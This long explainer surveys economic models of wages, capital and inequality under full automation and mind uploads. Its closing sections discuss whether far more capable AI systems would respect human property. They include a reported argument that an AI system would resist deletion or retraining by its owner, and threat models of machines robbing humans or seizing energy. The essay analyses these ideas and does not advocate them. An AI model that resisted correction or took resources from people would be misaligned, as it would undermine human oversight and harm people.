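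The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924, according to a passage quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. According to the same passage, there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Growing feed takes land that could be used for other things. *Reshaping the Landscape* reports that American farmers used about 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules in 1915.

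Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something, such as light work on small plots, but most were still replaced because their work was worth less than the cost of feeding and housing them. A person whose wage was capped at 10 cents could likewise earn less than they need to live on.

The analogy fails in other ways. A horse's owner kept the money its work earned and decided whether to breed more horses. Unlike horses, people may have income from land or shares, and they can vote for pensions or for limits on machines. They can also learn trades that did not exist when they were born.

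Another difference, which Simon pointed out, is that the supply of horses fell soon after demand did, and this does not necessarily happen with people. A horse was a kind of capital, because breeders could produce more at a fairly steady cost and stop when it was no longer profitable. Human labour has not been like that, which is why workers could capture the gains in Caselli and Manning's theorem. But because the human population wouldn't shrink quickly when wages fell, pay could also stay below subsistence for a long time while people lived on something else.

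The number of American horses later recovered. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) describes fifty years of growth to about ten million, long after the country had stopped ploughing with horses. Horses did well again because people with money wanted them around, so their security depended on their owners' wishes rather than on earning a living.

### The race between automation and investment

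Machines won't take over every task at once, so wages could rise for years before they fall. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing each one needs. In their model, machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one does not easily make up for doing less of another.

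Automation then has two effects on wages. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes their labour less scarce. If K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, measured so that a unit of either does the same amount of an automated task, labour loses its scarcity once machines can do a share of tasks equal to

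(K/L) / (1 + K/L)

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, workers lose their premium over machines once machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91 per cent, even though the other 9 per cent still need workers. In one illustration with this much capital, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85 per cent.

Investment works in the other direction. More capital per worker makes labour scarcer and raises the threshold, so the outcome depends on whether automation or investment moves faster. Suppose the share of tasks left to humans shrinks by a constant percentage each year and never reaches zero. In the long run, capital in the model grows at a yearly rate of

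(A − ρ − δ) / η

Here A is productivity, ρ is how impatient savers are, δ is how fast capital wears out, and η is how strongly people prefer steady consumption. Korinek and Suh use 0.5, 0.04, 0.1 and 2, which gives 18 per cent. With those values, wages grow for ever if the human share of tasks shrinks by less than 18 per cent a year. Faster automation speeds up wage growth until the share is shrinking by 9 per cent a year, and slows it beyond that. Above 18 per cent, investment can't keep up with automation, and wages fall to the same level as the return on capital and stay there. No rich country has sustained growth near 18 per cent a year, so these thresholds illustrate the mechanism but are poor forecasts.

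Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the two AGI scenarios, AGI arrives after 5 years and after 20 years, the two ends of the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton estimated in 2023.

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The human share of tasks shrinks by 1% a year, for ever | Rise for ever, at roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
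| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

By the model's formulas, the wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, so "collapse" here means a loss of nearly two-thirds, not a wage of zero. The wage cannot fall below the productivity level A, so if AI also automates research and productivity rises, wages can recover even when machines do everything.

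Adding a fixed factor changes the result much as it did in the one-good example. Korinek and Suh add a scarce mineral whose owners receive a tenth of all income. Wages in the business-as-usual scenario then peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always remain for humans. The wage settles at ρ + δ, which is 0.14 with the values above. Better technology no longer raises the long-run wage, because the extra income goes to the owners of the mineral.

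Whether wages can rise forever depends on whether there will always be work that machines can't do, and on whether land or materials hold back growth. Because the human brain is finite, it is hard to argue on technical grounds that such work will never run out. A better reason to expect some to remain is that people may choose to reserve certain jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible. Slowing automation could also help workers considerably, although society would give up a growing share of its output.

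### Pay measured in computing power

Restrepo's model puts more weight on the cost of running computers. He assumes that AGI can do any kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power is limited at any moment but keeps growing. He divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary.

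Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, perhaps with some humans alongside them. If humans alone did one essential kind, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the economy would stall. Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage does not imply that machines would leave some essential work to people. Restrepo points out that the theory never required both sides to specialise. A large enough country makes both goods itself, and its costs set the price at which the small country can sell.

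By then, a worker's wage equals the value of the computing power their work saves. If replacing an hour of work takes a certain amount of computing, and each unit of computing produces A units of output, the hourly wage is A times that amount. People whose work has not been automated earn less than this, because otherwise it would be profitable to automate it. The wage stays positive but stops growing with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second. All human brains together would supply at most about 10^28.

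He also argues that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If a small, representative group moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn the old wage. In a competitive economy, output is already as high as it can be, so moving them can't raise it. Their contribution outside the zone must therefore be worth at least the old wage.

This argument has the same weakness as the argument that a worker can always fall back on making things by hand. Restrepo says it assumes computing power and labour are the only scarce resources. People in the zone who need land or energy must compete for them with the AI economy. He thinks the danger is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of such resources.

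In *Discussion*, a published comment, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is the same under full automation as under no automation if productivity is the same, so workers who lose two-thirds of their pay are losing the premium that partial automation gave them. Restrepo's result and Korinek and Suh's can therefore both be right, but workers today have more reason to care about the comparison with today's wage.

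Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing power will keep growing as steadily as Restrepo assumes. Official price data show microprocessor performance per dollar improving by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. A job can also be technically possible to automate long before automating it is worth the money. They cite a 2024 analysis of work that computer vision could already do. It found that employing humans would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Such slow progress would give workers more time.

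How suddenly pay changes depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, Restrepo finds that workers move gradually out of each automated task, and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, enough computing power may already be available when someone works out how. Machines can then take over the task at once, and a group's wages drop when machines become able to do the last task its workers can do.

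Automation could also harm workers well before machines can do everything. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) examines the automation of junior jobs in which people learn to do senior ones. Suppose a junior earns 0.40 and a senior 0.60, and a machine then does the junior work for 0.36. If senior tasks receive 60 per cent of the sector's income, the paper's formulas give new wages of 0.36 for juniors and about 0.64 for seniors. Total lifetime pay rises a little, but more of it comes late, so at an interest rate of 50 per cent over half a career, the career's value to a beginner falls from 0.80 to 0.79. Fewer people choose it, which leaves fewer experienced workers a generation later. If the machine saves only a little money, total output ends up lower than before. People who are already senior gain, because they get the higher senior wage without having had the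 lower junior one.

The evidence for this model comes from industrial robots in the United States. Industries where robots mostly did junior tasks had larger falls in employment, and the pay gap between younger and older workers widened. Robots are still estimated to raise total output, so the damage depends on the savings being small. If machines could also do the senior work, experienced people would no longer be needed, and the models of full automation would apply.

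### The copied contract lawyer

Cheap labour might also come from copied human minds. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asks what would happen if people learned to copy a brain into a computer before they could write human-level AI. Computers could then run human minds, but only copies of existing ones. Since nobody would have to raise or train a copy, the number of skilled workers could grow as fast as factories could build computers for them.

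His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start with nothing. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether the copy could earn enough for some minimum standard of life. If contract lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of her own computer and body and repay it from her wages.

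The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Suppose contract lawyers earn 100 dollars an hour and this upload would accept a life on 5, including loan payments. Copying her pays at any wage above that, so unless somebody stops it, it continues until the wage is close to 5. Most uploads might find the idea repellent, but this makes little difference if one competent lawyer doesn't. The wage still falls to about the lowest that any upload in the trade will accept. There are then more contract lawyers than before, but a large fraction are copies of her, and many of the original ones have lost their work.

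Other professions are not safe just because no upload has trained for them. If the pay in some trade is high enough to cover the cost of learning it, copies can borrow money, study and enter it. (Hanson also expected this competition to favour uploads who value life even when it is hard.)

The result follows from the same zero-profit condition that Caselli and Manning used to prove their optimistic theorem. Workers gained in their model because the number of workers was fixed. If workers can be copied cheaply, labour becomes a product, and competition pushes its price down to the cost of making and running another worker. Unenhanced people would have to compete at that price even though their living costs were much higher. Hanson imagined an upload with a body 7 millimetres tall that thinks 260 times as fast as a person and uses 16 watts. A human body uses about 100 watts, so the upload would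 need about 1,600 times less energy for each hour of thinking. That design relies on molecular-scale mechanical computers, which nobody has built, but competition from even a much less efficient upload could push wages below what a human needs to survive.

Hanson mentions several things that could slow or limit this. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, and in creative work many copies of one person might be less useful than a varied group. New workers also need time to learn a job from colleagues, who at first would mostly be human. A family of copies might agree to limit its numbers to keep its wages up, much as a software company charges more than an extra copy costs to make. But this would protect wages only if no rival family could do the same work for less.

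Governments could ban or restrict copying, but Hanson argued against trying to delay uploads or keep them apart. He expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell, so he thought everyone could do better by accepting uploads or, at worst, taxing them. An unenhanced lawyer who had lost her practice would then live on her savings or her share of the tax.

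## Could unenhanced people live on what they own?

People who can no longer earn a living might live on income from property. Hanson thought this could make almost everyone better off in his upload scenario, in which wages fall but total wealth rises. Someone who owned a little of everything would lose their wages but gain more from their land, shares and other property, so they could stop working and still get richer every year.

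Much of that income would come from the loans that copies take out to pay for their computers and bodies. People with shares in the lenders would profit from the workers who had replaced them. This would require enough competition among uploads for repayments to take a large part of their wages. Lenders would also need protection against default. Hanson suggested they could refuse loans to any copy whose family of copies had deliberately defaulted before, or lend to the whole family at once. The law would have to allow both the copying and these loan contracts.

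Ordinary people would also need to own the right assets. A person whose wealth is mostly a house and the ability to work has almost no stake in firms that lend to uploads. Hanson proposed that people exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds while those wages were still worth something. He worried that tax laws push people into owning too much property, and that those who chose not to diversify would later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

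### Two households

The figures in this example are invented. The average household earns 60,000 dollars a year from work and 40,000 from what it owns. Uploads then cut wages by nine-tenths, while income from ownership rises tenfold. The last column adds a 13.5 per cent tax on income from ownership, which the government shares equally among all households.

| What the household owns | Income before | Income after | Income after, with the tax |
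|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| A tenth of the average | 64,000 | 46,000 | 94,600 |
| The average | 100,000 | 406,000 | 406,000 |
| Ten times the average | 460,000 | 4,006,000 | 3,520,000 |

Without the tax, a household needs 15 per cent of the average holding to break even. With the tax, nobody is worse off than before, as long as it doesn't shrink the economy. A formal model in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) gives a similar result. In that model, automation driven by higher productivity raises total consumption, but households with few skills and little wealth consume less than they would have without it, unless they receive transfers or ownership is broad.

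Hanson expected a ban on uploading to fail, because some country would develop the technology anyway. Delay could also make matters worse, because computers would keep getting cheaper and the first few uploads could then fill more of the jobs, and more suddenly. He preferred to tax uploads and their copies and pay the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose. Total wealth would then grow more slowly than without the tax but faster than without uploads. He admitted that governments often fail to identify who loses from a change. He also noted in a footnote that a tax on uploads would take money from poor copies and give it to relatively rich humans. Taxing the owners instead, as in the table, avoids that problem.

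Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also prefer taxing capital to slowing automation, using a model without uploads. People in the model differ only in how well they invest, which is enough to divide them into capitalists and workers. If automation outpaces the accumulation of capital, all income eventually goes to the capitalists. In that case, taxing capital to pay for a basic income helps workers more than deliberately slowing automation. Making it easier to invest also helps, partly because people who get better returns need to work less, which keeps labour scarcer. A rough calibration in the September 2024 draft found that automation in the United States was slower than the pace at which capitalists would eventually receive all income.

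### Why other people's savings used to raise wages

In the past, people with no capital still gained when others accumulated it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think full automation would end this. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was not true in the past but probably will be in the future.

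In their view, Piketty was wrong about the past because extra capital is of limited use without more workers. Someone with two hands gains little from a third hammer. When the rich bought more equipment, each piece earned less and each worker became more valuable. Suppose capital earns 40 of every 100 units of income, and its owners double their capital. If the rate of return falls by 60 per cent, they earn 32, and workers gain. Economists call labour and capital gross complements when adding capital lowers capital's share of income, as it does here. If the rate of return falls by only 10 per cent, the owners earn 72, and the two are gross substitutes.

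The evidence mostly suggests that capital and labour are complements. In rich countries, capital's share of income has stayed between 20 and 40 per cent, even though the amount of capital grew enormously. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

Robots that need no workers would stay useful however many were built, so labour and capital would become gross substitutes, and capital's share of income could rise towards 100 per cent. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment for underused workers. Within rich countries, a family that spent its fortune would have no wages to rebuild it.

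### Who owns the capital

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average gap between the incomes of two randomly chosen people, divided by twice the average income. It is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person has all of it. If 5 per cent of people shared all income equally and the rest had none, it would be 0.95.

Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth (corrected from 0.83). About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If everybody held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as wages became negligible.

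However, the mix of assets differs a lot. The poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house doesn't help make or run robots. Even the land under it may not be worth much, since the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Company shares are more likely to gain from automation, and their ownership is far more concentrated. The wealthiest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares held by households, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. The Gini coefficient would be 0.90 if everyone within each group owned the same amount. Ownership is also unequal within each group, so Trammell and Patel estimate that the coefficient is well over 0.9.

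They suggest that income inequality after full automation might settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95, even if everyone saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate. This figure is an illustration rather than a calculation. For comparison, the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich continued to save a larger share of their income or earn higher returns, inequality would keep rising. If two families started with equal fortunes, and one fortune grew by 10 per cent a year and the other by 8, the first would be about six times as large after a century.

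Ordinary savers may also find it hard to buy the assets that grow fastest. Private firms, which mostly raise money from large investors, held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected in a comment on the essay that even today's rich might not keep their position. Rapid change creates new forms of capital, and he expects AI systems to spot them before any human or index fund does, eventually leaving humans owning almost nothing. If he is right, Hanson's advice to diversify would help only for a while.

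### Would wages really disappear?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it will reach 100 per cent. That would require either that machines be perfect substitutes for people in everything or that capital grow without limit relative to labour. For capital to keep growing, each additional machine must earn enough to cover its yearly loss of value and reward savers for waiting. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes last year's chips obsolete. If a chip loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want 3 per cent, every new chip must earn 33 per cent a year, however many already exist. Once the return falls below that, capital stops growing, and its share might settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

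The difference matters to people who own nothing, because if labour's share fell from 60 to 20 per cent while the economy grew tenfold, total wages would still more than triple. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Albrecht's reply misses the point, because Trammell and Patel are asking what happens once machines have fully replaced labour. His objection holds for that end state, but Albrecht also asks whether the economy would reach it and how people would live in the meantime.

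### The dispute over a capital tax

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, progressive, global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality in wealth and pre-tax income from becoming extreme. They accept that the tax would discourage saving, which would do more economic harm than it does today because growth would depend on adding capital. Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying the tax.

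His argument depends on how savers respond. Suppose they insist on a 5 per cent return after tax, and firms use 100,000 dollars of equipment per worker. If the government takes half the return, equipment must earn 10 per cent before tax. Firms keep only the machines that earn that much, perhaps 60,000 dollars' worth, and the tax raises 3,000 dollars per worker. But firms must pay 3,000 dollars more for the equipment they keep, and they lose about 1,000 dollars of profit from the machines they give up. Competition lowers wages by both amounts, about 4,000 dollars in total, so a worker who received the 3,000 dollars in tax revenue would still be about 1,000 dollars worse off.

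A global agreement would stop people from moving capital to low-tax countries, but they could still save less. Albrecht therefore sees a contradiction in both predicting that capital will grow explosively and expecting its owners to bear the tax.

His objection is strongest while people still earn substantial wages. Once full automation has reduced wages to nothing, a person without property would gain from almost any transfer, even if the tax slowed growth. The case for a heavy capital tax is therefore much stronger after full automation than during the decades before it.

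Collecting it would be difficult, though. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She leaves her old equipment where it is and puts all new investment in the other country. According to Trammell and Patel, she would have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after around a decade at an interest rate of 5 per cent, and within a year at 100 per cent. Countries can put pressure on tax havens today partly because havens have small populations and so small economies. If robots did the work, the country that attracted the most capital could outgrow all the others and ignore their threats. Mowshowitz is more optimistic about enforcement on Earth and thinks the major powers could impose such a tax if they wanted to. He adds that an inheritance tax, which Trammell and Patel also favour, would raise little if the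 rich no longer died.

Other taxes might do less damage. In a later addition to their essay, Trammell and Patel say that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid back in equal amounts, would not discourage saving in an economy driven by capital alone. Albrecht also mentions taxing consumption and land. A consumption tax may be all a government needs to ensure that everyone has enough to spend. But it would still let a few people end up owning nearly everything, and Trammell and Patel want to spread ownership because they think power comes with it. In a note introducing the essay, Patel writes that he and Trammell don't see an obvious solution.

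Governments could also give people capital directly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares this "universal basic capital" with a basic income paid for by a capital tax. Both can produce the same after-tax incomes, but only if the basic income rises with total income from capital. If owners can hide assets or move them abroad, the tax leaves more inequality than shared ownership would. A tax on AI services could eventually stop mattering, because most of the income that AI makes possible may go to scarce hardware or human inputs.

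### When the winners can compensate the losers

An economic change is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. In the household example, the arrival of uploads is a Pareto improvement with the 13.5 per cent tax but not without it. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, ask when policy can make new technology a Pareto improvement. Policy can always do this if markets work well and transfers cost nothing, because the winners gain more than the losers lose. If transfers are costly, taxing the winners may reduce output so much that nobody can fully compensate the losers, who then have good reason to oppose the technology.

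When markets work badly, better technology can hurt everyone. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of American farming before the Great Depression. Farmers produced more, crop prices collapsed, and many farmers couldn't borrow money to move to cities. Farmers bought fewer manufactured goods, so city workers suffered too.

Korinek and Stiglitz are nevertheless fairly optimistic about compensation, because much of what the winners gain is a windfall. They treat machine labour as a perfect substitute for human labour, so output depends on capital K and on the sum of human labour H and machine labour M. When someone adds a small amount of machine labour, wages fall and capital earns more, and the two changes cancel out:

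(H + M) × fall in the wage = K × rise in the return on capital

For example, let output be the square root of capital times labour, with 100 units of capital and 100 workers. Output is 100, and workers and the owners of capital get 50 each. Now add machines that do the work of 44 workers. Output rises to 120, workers' pay falls to about 41.7, the owners of capital get 60, and the machines' owners get the other 18.3. The owners of the original capital did nothing to earn their extra 10. A government can take 8.3 of that to restore the workers' pay and still leave the owners better off than before.

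A tax on capital that existed before the technological change can fund compensation if the tax office can distinguish it from capital added later, since taxing new capital would discourage investment. Land is easier to tax because nobody can respond by making less of it. Korinek and Stiglitz also see compensation as a substitute for insurance. If people could have insured themselves before they knew whether they would be workers or inventors, the winners would already owe the losers a payment.

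### Bidding for land and energy

In their closing scenario, unenhanced people become poor because others want the same scarce resources. Rich people might buy enhancements that make them far more productive, then buy better ones to keep ahead of each other. Everybody else would have to make do with older technology. Eventually the enhanced might differ so much from the rest that economists could treat them like intelligent machines. Korinek says in an article from the Darden School of Business that people consume food and machines consume electricity, but both use scarce resources to keep themselves going.

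The Malthusian population mechanism would then apply to both people and machines. Machines keep getting better at producing things, and making another machine takes less and less energy and material, while a human being needs about as much food and space as ever. At first, people gain from trading with the machines. But as machines multiply, they bid up the price of anything in limited supply, such as land and energy, until human incomes no longer cover the necessities. The human population may fall even without starvation, as people have fewer children because they can't afford the space and education they want for them.

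An invented example shows how a household could get richer and then become unable to support itself, even though its income never falls.

| | Today | Early boom | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income | 50,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Price of land and energy, compared with today | 1 | 4 | 60 |
| Cost of the minimum the household needs | 10,000 | 40,000 | 600,000 |
| Left for everything else | 40,000 | 160,000 | −100,000 |

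By the last column, the household's income has grown tenfold and manufactured goods may cost almost nothing, but the household can't pay for basic food, heat and shelter. It would be safe if it owned enough land and energy to supply its own needs, because it wouldn't have to buy these things as their prices rose.

Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest that people should hold some resources that the law forbids them to sell. Without such a rule, people would be tempted to sell, because machines may be more patient than humans and could earn more from the same land. Energy gets used up, so people would need permanent rights to a regular supply. A government could instead pay everyone an income that rises with the prices of land and energy. In the last column, an income linked to general prices would probably be far too low. (Whether machines or enhanced people would respect any of these rights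 is a separate matter.)

The squeeze may be a long way off. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources, excluding urban land, receive around 5 per cent of world income, and they see few signs that this share is increasing. Humans use only a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and Korinek and Stiglitz accept that better technology might lift one resource limit after another. If resources become the main constraint, their owners will receive a much larger share of income, so a tax on land and energy would raise much more money just when people needed it.

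City housing could become a problem much sooner. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that even if wages kept up with the price of everything else, rich owners could take the homes near the centre, and workers would have to live further out and commute longer.

### How much would be enough?

The share of the economy that would keep everyone comfortable depends mainly on how far the economy has grown. Suppose comfort means three times today's average world income, which is roughly the standard of a rich country. If the human population stays the same, the required share is

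3 × P / G

G is the size of the economy as a multiple of today's, and P is the factor by which the cost of a comfortable life has risen relative to prices in general. With P at 1, everyone could be comfortable on 30 per cent of an economy ten times today's size, 3 per cent at a hundred times, or 0.3 per cent at a thousand times. If land and energy costs raised P to 40, the share needed in the largest of these economies would be 12 per cent.

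Mowshowitz is therefore right that a very small tax could support everyone in a vastly richer world, unless necessities became much more expensive. The early years would be harder. If wages disappeared when the economy had only doubled, giving everyone today's average income would take half of all output. An economy takes about 156 years to grow a hundredfold at 3 per cent a year, and about 25 years at 20 per cent. Much of the money would also have to cross borders, because countries with little capital would have little to tax. Trammell and Patel consider redistribution between countries even more utopian than a global capital tax.

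People could be comfortable and still very poor compared with the owners. If 99 per cent of people shared 1 per cent of the income of an economy a thousand times larger, the Gini coefficient would be at least 0.98. Their average income would be about ten times today's average, but only about a hundredth of the new one. That is more than enough for comfort if necessities stay cheap, but the owners could still outbid them for positional goods. Hanson expected people who chose not to make many copies of themselves to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage".

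Mowshowitz would gladly accept a world in which other people owned galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now and his family didn't age. But Patel thinks inequality on that scale would be hard to justify. Mowshowitz does take seriously the objection that wealth brings political power. The people who owned almost everything might also decide whether everyone else kept receiving their share.

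## Would more capable minds respect unenhanced people?

Income from shares or land is only as secure as the owner's property rights. Machines, uploads or augmented people who became much more capable than unenhanced people might be able to take their property, or vote to end the transfers that support them. The more capable minds might hold back because taking property would weaken the laws that protect their own, because they gain more from trade, or because they think it is wrong.

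### Short people and tall people

Hanson considered whether uploads might refuse to repay their loans and seize other people's property. He compared them with short people, who could kill all the tall people if they coordinated. They don't, partly because the killing might then spread to other groups, such as blond people, with no clear end. Short people also have tall friends and colleagues. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. Hanson therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and to borrow, lend and sell through the same institutions. He advised against banishing them to space, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property, and gave the same advice about any AI system capable of wanting to revolt.

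The comparison relies on similarities between short and tall people that humans and uploads might not share. Short people as a group are about as strong as tall people and need their work, and no obvious height separates the two groups. Friendship would also be harder, because at the speed Hanson imagined for his uploads, a one-minute wait for a human's reply would feel like more than four hours.

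In *Prefer law to values* (2009), Hanson no longer assumed that humans would be useful. He compared living among far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees want low prices and protection from theft, but they don't need the locals to value their skills. If the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to humans, he thought, human savings could buy "a comfortable if not central place" in the machines' world. What the machines wanted would then matter little, as long as they got it by trading. One reader objected that machines might concentrate power in a single ruler, and that the law would need some way to prevent this.

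The comparison to retirement also has a problem. Workers respect pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves and partly because pensioners vote, but a machine has no prospect of becoming an unenhanced human.

### Law among many powerful machines

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a blog essay replying to Hanson, explains how law could protect people who can't defend themselves. A single powerful machine dealing with one human might take his property whenever it was worth more than the cost of stealing it plus anything he could produce with it. But if there are many machines and none is stronger than the rest combined, they can all commit to siding with the victim of any robbery. A machine that wanted to rob humans would then have to recruit a majority in secret, and every machine it approached would have reason to report it, since the others might punish those who kept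 quiet.

Even a majority that could safely rob humans might decide against it because of the precedent it would set. Suppose unenhanced people own 1 per cent of all wealth and equally powerful machines own the rest. Taking everything the humans have would make the machines about 1 per cent richer. If the robbery also raised each machine's own risk of later losing everything by more than one percentage point, its expected loss would exceed its gain. On this argument, people are safer owning a small share of the world's wealth, because there is less to gain by robbing them.

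The precedent of robbing humans would worry the machines only if they couldn't tell who might be robbed next. If the law treated humans and machines as separate classes, the machines might see robbing humans as a special case and expect the robbery to stop there. The essay therefore recommends one set of laws for everybody, and suggests that a wide variety of robots and part-machine humans would help blur the distinction between humans and machines.

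This argument assumes that there are many machines of similar power, that they have property disputes of their own, and that they share courts with humans. It doesn't require humans to be useful or strong. It is also unclear how much of the law's present stability comes from compassion, which machines might lack. The essay suggests that criminals and hated minorities, for whom most people have little sympathy, suffer badly but usually less than they would without law, though it offers this only as an impression.

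### Trade as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that legal rights would give AI systems a reason to trade with humans instead of fighting them. Under present law, an AI system is property, so its owner can delete or retrain it if its goals differ from the owner's. A capable system would have reason to resist. Humans who expected this would have reason to shut it down quickly, which would give the system reason to act even sooner. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

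A contract not to fight would be worthless, because a breach might leave no court and nobody to sue. Smaller agreements are easier to enforce. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. An AI system could then agree to invent a vaccine in return for computing time, and if either side broke its promise, the other could sue. Both sides would gain from each exchange and could keep trading.

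The table shows the gains to one side in their model, using their illustrative figures.

| | The other side attacks | The other side trades |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Trade | 0 | 3 for each exchange |

A surprise attack ends the game, but trade can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

This total ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for it would generally just mean that more exchanges were necessary, but a sufficiently impatient trader would prefer to attack however many exchanges lay ahead. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, endless trade is worth

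3 / d

This is more than 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06 per cent. If the parties trade once a day, trade is the better choice for anyone who discounts the future by less than about 20 per cent a year, but if they trade only once a year, almost any impatience makes attack more attractive. The frequency and value of trade therefore matter as much as the right to trade.

Each side also needs some trust in the other, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. Let V be the total value of continued trade, and assume the other side will either attack at once or trade for ever. Trading is then the better choice if the probability that the other side will trade is greater than

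1,000 / (V − 4,000)

Each side must think peace is at least 50 per cent likely if trade is worth 6,000, but only 10 per cent likely if trade is worth 14,000.

There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between human groups. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other. In a randomized trial, Israelis who received a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But usefulness doesn't always protect people. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent, although this damaged the country's trade. In all these cases, the groups had roughly equal abilities.

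Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems every human right. They think a right to reproduce would be dangerous because copies could soon outnumber humans and coordinate with one another. They also oppose rights to self-improvement and comprehensive privacy, which could let a system become much stronger before humans noticed. If they are right, fully integrating Hanson's uploads would be risky for the same reasons.

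### When one side needs nothing from the other

Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument fails if humans have nothing an AI system wants. The system might buy humans' land or computers for a while, but only until they had none left to sell. Human labour could remain worth buying if the system was short of something humans don't use, such as specialised chips. If it was short of energy, which humans also use, it would do better to take the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". Humans could perhaps make an attack less profitable by arranging to destroy valuable resources if it succeeded.

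The weaker side can be safe if the stronger side needs it. Cleaner fish swim into the mouths of much larger predators to feed on debris, and the predators leave them alone. If machines didn't need unenhanced people, those people would have to rely on promises that burden the machines without benefiting them. Salib and Goldstein doubt, for this same reason, that humans could credibly promise AI systems a bare right not to be switched off. A machine's promise to keep respecting the property of people it no longer needed would seem equally doubtful, unless breaking it endangered the machine's own property.

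North American history shows what can happen when one group stops needing another. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White describes how French colonists and Algonquian peoples around the Great Lakes accommodated each other for generations, because they needed each other as allies and trading partners and neither could impose its will. By the early nineteenth century, American settlers mainly wanted land, and the accommodation collapsed. The law didn't prevent the losses that followed, and it caused many of them. After Congress began dividing tribal land into individual plots in 1887, Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934, partly because the government declared much of the undivided land surplus and opened it to settlers.

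The settlers had courts and strong property rights among themselves, and taking Native land did little to weaken either. A clear line separated the two groups, as the blog essay warned. The law still had some effect. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the taking of the Black Hills, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

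### Losing influence without a robbery

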